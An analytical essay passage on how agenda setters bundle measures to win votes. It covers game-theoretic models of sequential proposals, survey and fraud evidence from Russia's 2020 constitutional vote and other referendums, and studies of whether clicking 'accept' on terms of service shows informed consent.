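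Jones and Christakis (2025), in *Why Trump’s ‘One Big Beautiful Bill’ Is Bad for Democracy*, applied the argument to Donald Trump's plan to combine immigration, energy and tax legislation in one bill. They wrote that the plan "may also be anti-democratic". Their model supports that possibility, but showing that the bill defied the majority would require evidence of what legislators thought of each part. The plan also responded to a very thin majority in Congress, where members have strong reasons to bargain, and the model doesn't account for bargaining.

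### A setter who adapts to each vote

The voters in Jones and colleagues' model judge each package without considering what might be proposed later. Political theorists long believed that voters who think ahead were harder to manipulate.

The debate began with the fact that majority preferences can run in a circle. One majority may prefer x to y, another y to z, and a third z to x. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that when there are many possible policies, whoever sets the agenda can use such circles to lead voters to any outcome by presenting proposals in the right order. But he assumed that voters judge each proposal as if it were the last.

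Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast replied in 1984 that voters who foresee the later votes will refuse to take some of the steps, which limits the setter, often severely. They assumed, though, that the setter fixes the whole list of proposals in advance. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* objected that this literature covered only one special type of agenda, and that the wider variety found in Congress gives setters more influence, even over voters who think ahead.

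Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, drop the fixed list. Their setter chooses each proposal after seeing the result of the last vote. Each round works like this:

1. The setter proposes a policy.
2. The voters choose between it and the current default.
3. The winner becomes the default for the next round.

After the final round, the remaining default takes effect. Everyone knows everyone else's preferences, and the voters correctly predict what the setter will do next. The setter can't make binding promises about later proposals.

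Ali and colleagues illustrate this with four policies, w, x, y and z. The current law is z.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setter | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

With three rounds, the setter gets w even though all three voters prefer z to w. Working backwards from the last round shows why.

In the last round, the setter proposes the policy she likes best among those that can beat the default. If the default is z, only y can beat it, with the votes of voters 2 and 3. If the default is y, only x can beat it. If the default is x, she proposes w, and voters 1 and 3 pass it.

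With two rounds left, voters know what the last round will do with each default. Suppose the default is y and the setter proposes x. If x passes, the last round will turn it into w. If x fails, the last round will turn y into x. Voters are therefore really choosing between w and x, and voters 1 and 3 prefer w, so the proposal passes. The same reasoning gives the final outcome for every default and number of rounds.

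| Current default | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

In the first of three rounds, the setter proposes y. Voter 1 likes y least but votes for it, because passing y leads to w, while rejecting it leads to x. Voter 3 does the same. They then pass x in the second round and w in the third.

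Voters 1 and 3 would both rather keep z, and together they have enough votes to reject every proposal. But if z were still the default in the last round, the setter would propose y, voter 3's favourite, and voter 3 would accept it. Voter 1 knows this and settles for w. A binding agreement between the two voters would let them keep z, but they can't make one in this model.

McKelvey's setter would have made the same proposals to short-sighted voters. Here the voters see where the proposals lead and pass them anyway. If the list of proposals were fixed in advance, as Shepsle and Weingast assumed, the best she could get would be x, by scheduling x first and y second so that voters accept x to avoid y.

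### When the setter can always get her way

The example works because, for every policy except the setter's favourite, there is another policy that both she and a majority prefer. Ali and colleagues call a set of choices with this property manipulable. The setter can move from z to y, from y to x, and from x to w.

Their main theorem is that the setter gets her favourite policy from any starting default if and only if the choices are manipulable and there are enough rounds. When the number of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent between any two, one round fewer than the number of policies is always enough (three rounds for four policies). When policies vary continuously, as tax rates do, she can get as close to her favourite as she likes, given enough rounds.

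Voters have some protection if the choices are not manipulable. If a majority preferred x to w, for example, the setter could not replace x with anything she liked better, and no number of extra rounds would get her from z to w.

A setter can often create manipulability by adding issues. Suppose a vote is only about the length of the president's term. The current term is five years, and the middle voter wants to keep it, but the setter wants ten. Any proposal for a longer term will fail, because the middle voter and everyone who wants a term of less than five years will oppose it.

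With three or more issues, the setter is almost never stuck in this way. Ali and colleagues treat each policy as a point in space, with one dimension for each issue, and assume that people prefer points closer to their own ideal. At any point other than her ideal, the setter can make small sideways moves that leave her almost as well off. With at least three dimensions, one of these moves nearly always pleases a majority. She then adds a step towards her own ideal, small enough that the majority still prefers the result.

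This gives the setter a reason to bundle a disputed issue with unrelated ones, including ones already settled the way she wants. The argument applies even when the voters largely agree and only the setter wants something very different.

### Adding money to the package

The setter's task is even easier when proposals can include transfers of money. If any voter has something to lose, the setter can take part of it, keep some and share the rest among all the other voters, so that everyone except the loser prefers the new proposal. Transfers therefore make any set of choices manipulable, provided that no single voter can veto the result.

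The setter also needs few rounds. If there are n voters and a proposal needs q votes, n/(n − q) rounds, rounded up, are enough. With 99 voters, that is three rounds under a simple majority of 50 or a two-thirds majority of 66, and eleven if 90 votes are required. Supermajority rules slow the setter down, but only unanimity or an individual veto stops her.

Suppose three voters hold 50, 30 and 20 dollars of a shared fund and the setter holds nothing. She can take the whole fund in three rounds:

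| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Setter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| After round 1 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| After round 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| After round 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

If the first-round proposal failed, the setter would still have two rounds, enough to take the shares of voters 1 and 2. Both voters expect to end up with nothing whether or not it passes, so Ali and colleagues assume that they vote for it.

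This is a weak point, because the voters are indifferent and could just as well refuse. The theorem requires only that voters break a tie between two outcomes the same way each time. If they instead broke ties against the setter in the first round and for her in the last two, voter 3 would keep the 20 dollars. Resentment alone might produce that result among real people.

The setter in this example never pays anybody. Ali and colleagues stress that the ability to move money around is enough to give her control. Voters accept one proposal after another because each voter expects that refusing would be no better, whereas in the fair-bargain view they accept a loss because they receive something for it.

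### Why deadlines help the setter

All of this depends on the bargaining having a last round. In *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, Diermeier and Fong (2008) study a setter who can keep reopening a policy for as long as she wants. They find that voters then have a reason to protect one another's benefits, because a voter who helps strip a colleague today may be the next to lose. This limits what the setter can take.

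Ali and colleagues apply later work of this kind to their own example.

| Starting default | One round | Three rounds | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | w | y |
| y | x | w | y |
| x | w | w | w |

With no deadline, the setter can't get from y to x. Voters 1 and 2 prefer x to y, but they know that she would then propose w, which voters 1 and 3 would pass. Voter 2 likes w least, and so joins voter 3 in keeping y. The setter would do better if the voters could trust her to leave x alone, but they wouldn't believe such a promise.

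A last round solves this problem for the setter, because she can't reopen a policy after it. Ali and colleagues prove that, when the number of policies is finite and nobody is indifferent, a setter never does better with unlimited rounds than with one. She does best with several rounds and a firm end. They suggest she might therefore invent a crisis or tie her proposal to something with a deadline, such as raising the limit on government debt. When money is involved, three rounds' notice of the deadline is enough under a simple majority.

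A measure that voters can't reverse might serve the same purpose as a deadline. If the setter could make x permanent, voters 1 and 2 would accept it in place of y, because they would no longer fear w. Measures that weaken courts or elections could have this effect, although neither paper examines them.

### Which institutions meet the conditions

The closest match is probably a legislature working on an annual budget. A committee chair or party leader often controls what comes to a vote, there is plenty of money to move around, and members know one another's views fairly well. The budget also has a deadline, with time for several proposals before it.

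Research on the US Congress also provides evidence that setting the agenda is valuable. Ali and colleagues cite studies by Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler, who found that committee chairs have disproportionate influence on policy, and by Alexander Fouirnaies, who found that interest groups give more money to legislators with control over procedure. These findings fall well short of showing that chairs can dictate the outcome.

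Ordinary legislation fits less well, because a legislature can revisit it every year. Even an expiry date may not be final. Congress wrote the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 to expire in 2010, and Senator Dianne Feinstein called this "critical to my decision to support this legislation" because lawmakers could then reconsider them. Congress later extended the cuts to 2012.

Whether having several agenda setters is a safeguard depends on how they share the job. Ali and colleagues point to earlier research in which the right to propose passes from one person to another, and whoever makes the final proposal is effectively a dictator. They leave open what happens when a committee controls the agenda jointly, and how much voters could protect themselves by forming blocs. A bloc would have helped in the four-policy example, where voters 1 and 3 lost z only because they couldn't rely on each other.

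Vetoes offer stronger protection. If a constitutional court or a second chamber must approve every change, the setter can't bypass it by building a majority. A veto that others can override is weaker. The US president can block a bill, but two-thirds of both houses of Congress can pass it anyway, so a setter with enough rounds of voting could in theory get the outcome she wants.

The setter's power also depends on what she knows about the voters. Ali and colleagues assume that "all preferences are commonly known", as they put it in slides presenting their paper. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) relaxes this assumption and finds that a setter who can make revised offers may lose her whole advantage, because she ends up competing with her own future proposals. However, she can regain it if a proposal needs at least two votes, the voters' private information is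 equally good and nearly perfect, and everyone is very patient.

A national referendum usually gives the setter only one round. In the four-policy example, one round changes the law from z to y, and a majority prefers y to z. Ali and colleagues' theorem therefore does little to explain how a single referendum could go wrong. Jones and colleagues' result applies more directly, because y may itself be a package. A majority has to prefer the whole package to the current law, but may still oppose most of its measures.

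## Do popular measures change the result? Evidence from constitutional votes

The popular part of a package changed the result if the harmful part would have failed alone, but countries don't hold a second vote without the popular part to find out. The best available evidence comes from Russia's 2020 vote, because pollsters and academics surveyed Russians before, during and after it.

### Russia's single question

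The Russian constitution barred Vladimir Putin from standing again when his term ended in 2024. On 15 January 2020 he announced a set of constitutional changes and, according to Good Authority's *Russia's referendum could keep Vladimir Putin in power until 2036*, at first denied that their purpose was to keep him in office. He also invited the public to propose amendments. *The Value of Values for Autocrats* (Hale 2025) reports that in February Putin backed a clause defining marriage as the union of a man and a woman, and that he sent it to parliament with other additions on 2 March. Valentina Tereshkova, a member of parliament and the first woman in space, did not propose resetting his term count so that he could run again until 10 March, when she raised it from the floor. The lower house adopted her proposal almost at once.

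The reset allowed Putin two more six-year terms, which could keep him in office until 2036. Another amendment tightened the limit for every later president to two terms in total.

The package made 206 changes to 46 articles. *Building voting coalitions in electoral authoritarian regimes* (Chaisty and Whitefield, 2023) lists the ones aimed at people outside Putin's loyal following. Some promised material benefits: pensions would rise every year, and the minimum wage would be at least enough to live on. Others appealed to patriotism and tradition, for example by protecting "historical truth" and barring officials from holding foreign bank accounts. In a January poll reported in Statista's *Opinion on constitutional changes Russia*, 91 percent of respondents viewed the pension clause favourably and 90 percent the wage clause. The wage clause cost the government little, because an ordinary law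 had already raised the minimum wage to subsistence level in 2018.

The law did not require a popular vote on the changes, because parliament could make them with the consent of the regional legislatures. Krivonosova (2020) explains in *Electoral events in Russia during the COVID-19 pandemic* that Putin introduced a new kind of ballot, the "all-Russia vote". Unlike a Russian referendum, it needed no minimum turnout, could be called by the president himself, and required voters to give a single answer on all the changes. This made Putin the agenda setter for the procedure as well as the contents.

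Officials then drew attention to the popular part. Andreychuk reports in *Where was the “people’s will” in Russia’s “referendum”?* that state media concentrated on the social guarantees, about a tenth of the package, and did not mention the reset. The government's online voting website at first left the reset out of its summary. When journalists asked why the advertising left it out too, Putin's spokesman said there were "far too many" amendments to mention them all. Opponents had no free airtime, media outlets refused their paid advertisements, and the state communications regulator blocked the No campaign's website.

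People who looked for the information could still find it, as the constitutional lawyer Sergei Belov points out in *2020 Constitutional Amendments in Russia*, though he agrees that official publicity emphasized social guarantees and even the responsible treatment of animals. But many people had not followed the details. In February, before the reset was part of the package, only 31 percent of respondents told the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, that they clearly understood the main points of the amendments.

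### How much of the majority was real

Voting ran from 25 June to 1 July. The official result was 78 percent in favour on a turnout of 68 percent.

There is strong evidence of fraud in Russia's 2020 constitutional vote. Polling stations report numbers of ballots, not percentages, so a result of exactly 85.0 percent should be no more common than one of 85.3 percent. *Suspect peaks in Russia's “referendum” results* (Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenitchnikov, 2020) analysed returns from 96,765 stations and found whole-number percentages at about 3,670 more of them than chance would produce, the largest excess in any federal election under Putin. In the town of Klintsy, odd-numbered stations reported a turnout of 90.0 percent and even-numbered ones 91.0 percent.

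The stations fell into two clusters. One centred on a turnout of about 43 percent and a yes vote of about 65 percent, with no sign of the suspicious round numbers. The other had much higher turnout and yes votes, and the round numbers were concentrated there. If the first cluster reflects genuine voting across the country, about 28 percent of registered voters voted yes (65 percent of the 43 percent who turned out), compared with 53 percent in the official count. The Moscow Times (2020) reported Shpilkin's estimate that up to 22 million votes might be fraudulent.

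Surveys also suggest a smaller majority. In Hale's national survey the following spring, 66 percent of those who said they had voted reported voting yes. In Chaisty and Whitefield's survey, taken within six weeks of the vote, the figure was 56 percent before they adjusted it to match the statistical estimates. Tkachev concludes in *Who voted against the amendments?* that fraud enlarged the victory but did not decide it.

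That seems right for invented ballots, but real voters can also be coerced. Golos, an independent election-monitoring movement, called forced voting "ubiquitous", according to Meduza's *‘Nothing more than a PR campaign’*, and many people voted at their workplaces while managers watched. Statistical tests can't identify someone who votes yes because an employer insists.

### An experiment with reminders

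Hale tested whether the popular part could have won votes for the package. In spring 2021, interviewers telephoned 900 people in St Petersburg and Arkhangelsk, a region in Russia's north-west. They reminded each person of the previous summer's vote and asked how they would vote if it were held again on the same amendments. A randomly chosen third heard only that there had been about a hundred changes. Another third also heard that one of the changes said marriage should be between a man and a woman. The rest heard instead that one allowed the current president to run for another two terms.

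| Example given | People | Would vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 302 | 39% |
| Marriage clause | 299 | 65% |
| Reset of Putin's terms | 299 | about 46% |

With groups of this size, the difference between any two has a margin of error of about 8 points. The 26-point gain from mentioning marriage is well outside that margin, but the 7-point gain from mentioning the reset is within it and isn't even weakly statistically significant in some of Hale's calculations.

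The marriage clause mainly won over people who did not intend to vote for Putin. Among them, the most consistent moral conservatives became 74 points more likely to say yes, while those who were not conservative hardly responded. Putin's supporters did not react against the clause. In Hale's national survey, moral conservatives who did not support Putin made up 28 percent of adults, a large group for a leader seeking votes beyond his own supporters.

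However, everyone in the experiment was asked about the same package, and only the reminder differed. The experiment therefore measures the effect of drawing attention to a popular measure that is already in the package. It does not show how people would have voted if the marriage clause had been left out, or if they could have answered separately on the reset.

Some respondents may also have answered a different question from the one Hale intended. Having just heard about marriage, they may have said yes to traditional marriage and forgotten the rest of the package. Hale replies that 82 percent of people support traditional marriage when asked directly, far more than the 65 percent who said yes here. But about 65 percent would also say yes if three-fifths of the group were answering about marriage and the others about the package (0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 39). The true effect on support for the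 package could then be much smaller than 26 points.

Both regions have also historically been more liberal than the rest of Russia, and Hale expects that a national experiment would have found a larger effect. That is plausible because the rest of the country has more conservatives to persuade. But more of those conservatives may already support the package, leaving fewer people to win over.

Reminding the third group about the reset did not reduce support for the package, as it should have if that support depended on people overlooking the reset. This may be because many people already knew about it. In the national survey, 64 percent correctly identified the reset as part of the package, compared with 75 percent for the marriage clause. But nobody in the experiment heard both examples together, so it can't show whether the marriage clause would have affected support in the same way among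 people who were also thinking about Putin's extra terms.

Hale's registered plan for the experiment, *Conservative Values and Term Limits* (2021), included a fourth group of about 300 people who would hear about annual pension increases. The published article reports three groups and notes that the other 300 respondents "were used for a different study". A pension result would be valuable because the other main survey suggests that benefits mattered more to voters than traditional values did.

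### Why people said they voted yes

Chaisty and Whitefield conducted that survey. They interviewed 1,200 Russians by telephone between 20 July and 11 August 2020 and asked each for the main reason for their decision. Only 17 percent of the electorate supported the reform mainly because it let Putin stay in power, and almost as many opposed it mainly to stop him.

Putin's core supporters, who planned to vote for him and thought the government served most people well, made up a quarter of the electorate. Even among yes voters in this group, only 47 percent gave the reset as their main reason for voting yes. Among yes voters outside the core, material benefits such as pensions and the minimum wage accounted for 43 percent of the reasons given. These voters also tended to be poorer, or more supportive of state intervention in the economy, than the core supporters.

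Chaisty and Whitefield conclude that the added amendments let the government build a majority it would not otherwise have had. The survey shows that the government needed votes from people whose main reason for voting yes was not the reset. It is weaker evidence that those people would have voted against the reset alone, because a person who likes two measures can name only one as the main reason. A pensioner who mildly favoured a longer presidency and strongly favoured a higher pension would have answered "pensions", but might have voted yes to each measure separately.

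Neither study compares a package with separate votes. A better experiment would randomly assign some people to vote on the reset alone, some on the pension and marriage clauses alone, and some on everything together. Suppose the package won 60 percent. If the reset alone won 45 percent, the popular clauses would have changed the result, but if it won 58 percent, they would only have enlarged the majority.

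### How the reset might have done alone

Some pollsters did ask about the reset separately, and the answers depended on the date and perhaps on the method. In March, just after parliament had added the reset, the Levada Center interviewed people in their homes and found 48 percent in favour and 47 percent against. In a telephone poll at the end of June, it found 52 percent in favour and 44 percent against.

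The June poll also shows how views of the reset lined up with votes on the package:

| View of the reset | Voted or would vote for the package | Voted or would vote against, or spoil the ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 89% | 10% |
| Disapprove | 10% | 88% |
| Hard to say | 2% | 1% |
| Number of people | 682 | 295 |

These figures give a rough estimate of how a separate vote on the reset would have gone. Among the 977 people with a clear voting intention, 70 percent backed the package. If they had voted on the reset alone, according to their stated views, about 636 would have voted yes and 328 no, a majority of 66 percent. By this estimate, the package added about 4 points to the reset's support and did not change the outcome.

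Together with Chaisty and Whitefield's survey, this suggests that many people approved of the reset without caring much about it. For them, the promise of better pensions may have mattered more as a reason to vote than as compensation for accepting something they disliked. Someone who would have stayed home during the pandemic if the vote had been only about Putin's future terms might have turned out because pensions were also on the ballot.

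However, the estimate could easily be too low. By late June, Russians had seen months of one-sided publicity for the package, and people who liked the rest of it may have persuaded themselves to like the reset too, as Krishnarajan's experiments would suggest. A poll taken after they changed their minds would understate the package's influence. Some respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise Putin to a telephone interviewer.

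An opposition poll suggests a larger effect. Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation surveyed Russians by telephone before and after the reset was added to the package. Support for the amendments fell from 67 to 56 percent, and the share who thought the amendments' whole purpose was to keep Putin in power rose from 43 to 60 percent. In the later poll, 47 percent said they favoured, or probably favoured, Putin remaining in office after 2024. If that figure is a fair guide to how a separate vote on the reset would have gone, the popular measures raised support by 9 points and turned a near-tie into a comfortable lead.

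The ACF was campaigning against Putin, and other things happened between the two polls. But its figure for Putin's future is close to Levada's from the same month, and Levada's deputy director, Denis Volkov, described a similar pattern. He said the reset turned many people against the amendments, including some of Putin's supporters, and that support recovered once the pandemic drew attention back to the social measures (summarised in Goble, 2020, *Pandemic has Helped Putin Recover Support for Constitutional Amendments, Volkov Says*).

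So the popular part probably raised the yes vote by a few percentage points, perhaps as many as ten. Whether that decided the outcome depends on which month we use to measure public opinion of the reset.

### Loyalty, television and a divided opposition

Loyalty to Putin explains much of the support for the reset. In Levada's March poll, 89 percent of those who wanted him as president after 2024 approved of the reset, compared with 6 percent of those who did not. Loyalty explains less of the vote for the whole package. When Hale compared people with the same opinion of Putin's performance, the most morally conservative were 53 percentage points more likely than the least conservative to report voting yes.

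The opposition was badly divided. The Communist Party liked some of the social and patriotic amendments and abstained when parliament voted on the package, then late in the campaign called for a no vote. Navalny and the liberal party Yabloko favoured staying away. More than 70 percent of Communist supporters did not vote, according to Chaisty and Whitefield, and 80 percent of the opposition supporters who stayed at home said their vote would not matter. Some opponents thought the package gave the president too much power, while others disliked the clauses that gave parliament more.

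These divisions reduced the no vote, but a united opposition might still have lost. In Levada's June poll, about 42 percent of all respondents had voted for the package or planned to, and 18 percent had voted against or planned to. A quarter did not intend to take part. Krivonosova cites Levada polling in which 58 percent of such people opposed the amendments. If all those opponents had voted, the no side would have reached about 33 percent of adults, still well below the yes side's 42. This assumes that respondents felt free to answer honestly, and that a united campaign would have brought out existing opponents but not changed anyone's mind.

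The effect of media control is harder to separate from the effect of the package. Tkachev reports that among Russians under 40, 53 percent of those who favoured the amendments trusted television news, compared with 23 percent of those who opposed them. This does not prove that television changed votes, because people who distrust the government may avoid its channels. But the package let state television spend the campaign on popular amendments such as the one on pensions, which it could not have done if the reset had been the only question. In Hale's experiment, a few words about marriage changed opinion substantially, which suggests that such coverage could matter a lot.

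Hutcheson and McAllister (2021), in *Consolidating the Putin Regime*, attribute the result mainly to differences between regions. Those differences could reflect loyalty, pressure on voters or fraud.

### France, Venezuela, Turkey and Uzbekistan

Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte used a popular measure in a similar way in 1851. He was the elected president of France, and the constitution barred him from a second consecutive term. On 2 December he dissolved the National Assembly by force. The same day he restored the vote to all adult men. A law the Assembly passed the year before had taken it from about 3 million of them. He then asked voters to approve his continued authority and a new constitution based on his proposals, which included a ten-year term for the head of state. By the official count, about 92 percent voted yes.

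Bonaparte had restored the right to vote by decree before anyone voted, so it was not strictly part of the package, and a Frenchman could use it to vote no. But it was far from clear what would happen if voters said no. Bonaparte controlled the army and had imprisoned leading opponents, and much of the country was under martial law. More people may have voted for him out of fear of disorder than out of gratitude.

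In Venezuela, including a popular measure was not enough to win a constitutional referendum. In December 2007 Hugo Chávez asked voters to approve changes to 69 articles of the constitution, split into two blocks with a yes-or-no question for each. The first block included both a six-hour working day and unlimited re-election for the president. Voters rejected both blocks by about 51 percent to 49.

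Fourteen months later, Chávez proposed removing term limits, with no change to working hours. The proposal passed with about 55 percent of the vote. Yes votes rose from 4.4 million to 6.3 million, and no votes from 4.5 million to 5.2 million.

The two votes show that a leader can lose with a generous package and win without one. They are weaker evidence that removing the popular measures helped, because the proposals also differed in other ways. The 2007 package would have weakened the central bank's independence and committed the state to socialism, which gave many people other reasons to object, and *All or Nothing* suggests that such dislikes weigh heavily. The 2009 proposal also lifted term limits for governors, mayors and legislators, so local politicians had more reason to campaign for it.

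Turkey's 2010 vote shows how a package can attract people who have doubts about it. The amendments changed how the country chose senior judges, but they also protected personal data, gave public employees collective bargaining rights and removed the legal immunity of the leaders of the 1980 coup. Some liberals read the package, decided that the good outweighed the bad, and campaigned under the slogan "Not enough, but yes". Not everyone saw the judicial changes as harmful at the time, and the European Commission called the reform a step in the right direction.

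Turkey's parliament voted on the amendments one by one before the public voted on them as a single package. One amendment, which would have made it harder to ban political parties, fell three votes short of the 330 it needed and was dropped. The separate votes removed this safeguard but left the judicial changes in place, so voting separately does not always remove the harmful part of a package.

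Uzbekistan's vote of April 2023 closely resembles Russia's. Voters answered a single question on whether to approve a rewritten constitution that declared the country a "social state", expanded social guarantees and strengthened the rights of people under arrest. It also lengthened the presidential term from five years to seven and restarted the term count for President Shavkat Mirziyoyev, who was in his second and last term. The official result was 90 percent in favour on a turnout of about 85 percent. Observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe found that the vote lacked genuine political competition, so the result is weak evidence of how people would have voted on the presidential terms separately.

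An earlier draft would also have ended the right of Karakalpakstan, an autonomous region in the west of the country, to secede. Large protests broke out there in July 2022, at least 21 people died, and Mirziyoyev withdrew that change while keeping the rest. People in Karakalpakstan had noticed a loss that fell on them in particular and protested before the vote. The harm from the extra presidential terms was spread more thinly across the whole country and provoked no comparable protests.

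### What comparisons between countries can show

Leaders often combine an escape from term limits with other changes. Hale mentions Tunisia in 2002, where the package included human rights provisions, and Tajikistan in 2016, where it included principles of secularism. Baturo and Elgie (2018), in *Why do authoritarian regimes adopt bicameralism?*, suggest that creating a second chamber of parliament can also help to mask more controversial reforms, because it looks like an addition to democracy. This is one of several explanations they offer for new second chambers, alongside reconciliation after a conflict and the wish to control a legislature in which the opposition has gained seats.

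Hale also cites Dawson and Young's *Presidential Tenure and Constitutional Provisions*, which compares recent cases in Central Africa, as evidence that leaders package their escapes from term limits with more attractive reforms. The paper's main finding, however, is that constitutional rules do constrain presidents, though not always as much as one would expect. On the consequences of these escapes, Hale cites a 2023 study by Maboudi, Nadi and Eisenstadt, which links a successful escape from term limits to a much longer stay in office.

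This research helps explain why a leader would bundle measures and what he stands to gain. It does not measure how many votes the popular part adds, and a simple comparison of countries could give the wrong answer. Suppose a popular part always adds 10 points, and leaders include one only when they expect to lose without it. A leader who would get 55 percent without it leaves it out, and one who would get 45 percent adds it, so both end up with 55 percent. An observer comparing the two votes would wrongly conclude that the popular part had no effect.

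### When the measures were separate

In 2009, Azerbaijan's government instead put a long list of constitutional changes to voters as separate questions on the same day. One asked whether to remove the limit on presidential terms. Officially, all of them passed with around nine-tenths of the vote. Separate questions do little for voters if opponents can't campaign or officials don't count the votes honestly.

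The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck is known for combining repression with welfare. A law of 1878 banned socialist organisations, meetings and newspapers, and between 1883 and 1889 he introduced insurance against sickness, accidents, disability and old age, partly to win workers away from socialism. These were separate laws, although people sometimes describe them as a single bargain, so members of the Catholic Centre Party, for example, could vote against the ban in 1878 and later support sickness insurance.

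Workers did not have to give up socialism to receive the insurance either, and many remained socialists. The socialists' share of the national vote rose from under 8 percent in 1878 to nearly 20 percent in 1890. The ban was temporary, so parliament had to vote each time Bismarck wanted to extend it. In January 1890 a majority refused to extend it. When the ban lapsed that autumn, workers kept their insurance.

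## Does clicking "accept" on terms of service show consent?

Few people vote on a constitution more than once or twice, but most often accept packages from companies. Anyone who opens a social network account presses one button to accept both the popular service and every clause in the company's terms. The company is the agenda setter, and the default is going without the service. Researchers can't rerun a referendum with different contents, but they can change the terms on a screen and record how long people look at them. Studies of terms of service therefore give better evidence of what people know when they agree.

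### What users give up

Clauses about data let a company record what people write and do, combine it with information from other websites, and use it for advertising or to train AI systems.

An arbitration clause sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and often stops customers from suing as a group. A customer who loses $30 won't hire a lawyer to get it back, but a million such customers suing together could recover $30 million. The clause protects a company from the courts much as ending court review protects a government.

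A modification clause lets the company change the terms on its own, usually after giving notice, and treats continued use as acceptance. So someone who read the terms last year and liked them may be using the service under different terms today.

American law generally holds customers to terms they haven't read. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn held that signing a standard form gives "blanket assent" to its reasonable terms (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, 2009). On this view, clicking "accept" shows consent, but only to the sort of terms a customer could expect.

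Courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms that customers have accepted. In 2007 a California appeals court struck down an arbitration clause in a T-Mobile phone contract that banned group lawsuits. It reasoned that customers have little reason to study the terms of a cheap service, and that companies have every incentive to write those terms to their own advantage. But four years later, the US Supreme Court ruled in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* that federal law overrides California's rule against such bans.

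### How companies design the choice

The simplest technique is to have one button accept everything. Obar, a communication researcher at York University in Canada, argues that companies share the blame when people agree to terms they have ignored, because the design of the "I agree" button encourages people to do so.

Companies also withhold the service until the user accepts. New users have already decided to join when they see the terms, which are then just an obstacle. Existing users who refuse new terms have more to lose, such as years of photos, messages and contacts. This gives the company more bargaining power, as the threat of closed schools did for Romer and Rosenthal's superintendent.

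Companies often promise a better product when they introduce new terms. In March 2026 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, announced that it would train AI models on how people used its coding assistant, Copilot, unless they opted out. GitHub told users that taking part would make code suggestions more accurate and help catch bugs.

Finally, a company can make refusal slow or expensive. In *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), BEUC, a European consumer organisation that has filed complaints against Meta, criticises the screens that Meta showed Facebook and Instagram users from November 2024. Users first chose between paying for a service without ads and using a free one with ads. Those who chose ads then saw a message that they were "all set". Only people who continued past it were offered ads based on less of their personal data. BEUC thinks it highly likely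 that the vast majority never got that far.

Those who did got ad breaks that interrupted their browsing. BEUC objects that a company doesn't have to add interruptions just because it lacks data about a user. Meta removed the "all set" screen in January 2026 but kept the breaks.

### How much people read

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested how much people would accept without noticing. They asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its terms said the company would share users' data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and that users would pay for the service with their first-born child.

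About 74 percent of people skipped the privacy policy by choosing a "quick join" option. Everyone saw the terms of service. These take about 16 minutes to read at a normal speed, but people spent an average of 51 seconds on them. 93 percent accepted the terms, and 98 percent missed the clauses about data sharing and children.

According to Sovern, who discussed an early draft of the study, nine participants expressed concern about the first-born clause, and all nine signed up anyway. They may have assumed, correctly, that no court would enforce the clause. A later study, *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022), reports that 83 percent of participants accepted terms requiring them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ".

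Absurd clauses can show that people don't read terms, but they are weak evidence of what people would knowingly accept. People who refused NameDrop's terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who agreed. Reading may have put them off, or people who were already suspicious may have read more.

Participants in an experiment also have little at stake, so evidence from real shoppers is valuable. Bakos and colleagues used records of every web page that a large panel of American households visited in one month of 2007. They looked for visits to software companies whose sites linked to the licence, the contract that governs use of the software. In the published version, which covers 48,154 monthly visitors and 90 companies, only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence.

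The working paper also covers a smaller set of 66 companies. Shoppers looked at a licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to companies that sold software. Half of those looks lasted 29 seconds or less, though an average licence would take at least eight minutes to read. Shoppers rarely read about licences elsewhere either. Bakos and colleagues checked 25 popular review, consumer and technology sites and found only three shoppers who had opened a page with information about licence terms.

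These companies let people buy without seeing the licence. Companies that put the terms on the screen may get a few more readers, but NameDrop did this and people still spent less than a minute on its terms.

### Whether understanding changes the answer

Better screens would solve much of the problem if people refused bad terms once they understood them. Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*. They asked 293 parents of young children to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app, and showed each parent the same privacy policy in one of six designs. The parents then took a six-question quiz and needed five correct answers to pass.

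| Design | Passed at first attempt | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | 17% |
| Key terms highlighted | 19% | 19% |
| Highlights in timed sections | 31% | 25% |
| Highlights with simple explanations | 21% | 41% |
| Highlights and explanations in timed sections | 15% | 44% |
| Plain text, then a timed slide summary | 42% | 31% |

Each group had only about 50 people, and the designs with the best and worst results were the only two that differed reliably. The last three designs also required parents who failed the quiz to review the material and try again, which probably added to the burden. Even with the slide summary, most parents failed on their first attempt.

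Parents often overestimated how well they understood the terms. In the plain-text group, 82 percent said they understood them, but only 17 percent passed the quiz.

In the first three designs in the table, parents could consent whatever their score. Of the 110 who failed, 107 consented, as did 31 of the 32 who passed, so a parent's click was almost no evidence of whether they had understood the policy.

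Understanding may still matter in some cases. The policy described fairly ordinary uses of data, and parents who understood it may have sensibly decided they didn't mind. A stronger test would give half the parents a version with a clause that most parents dislike, then check whether those who noticed the clause were more likely to refuse.

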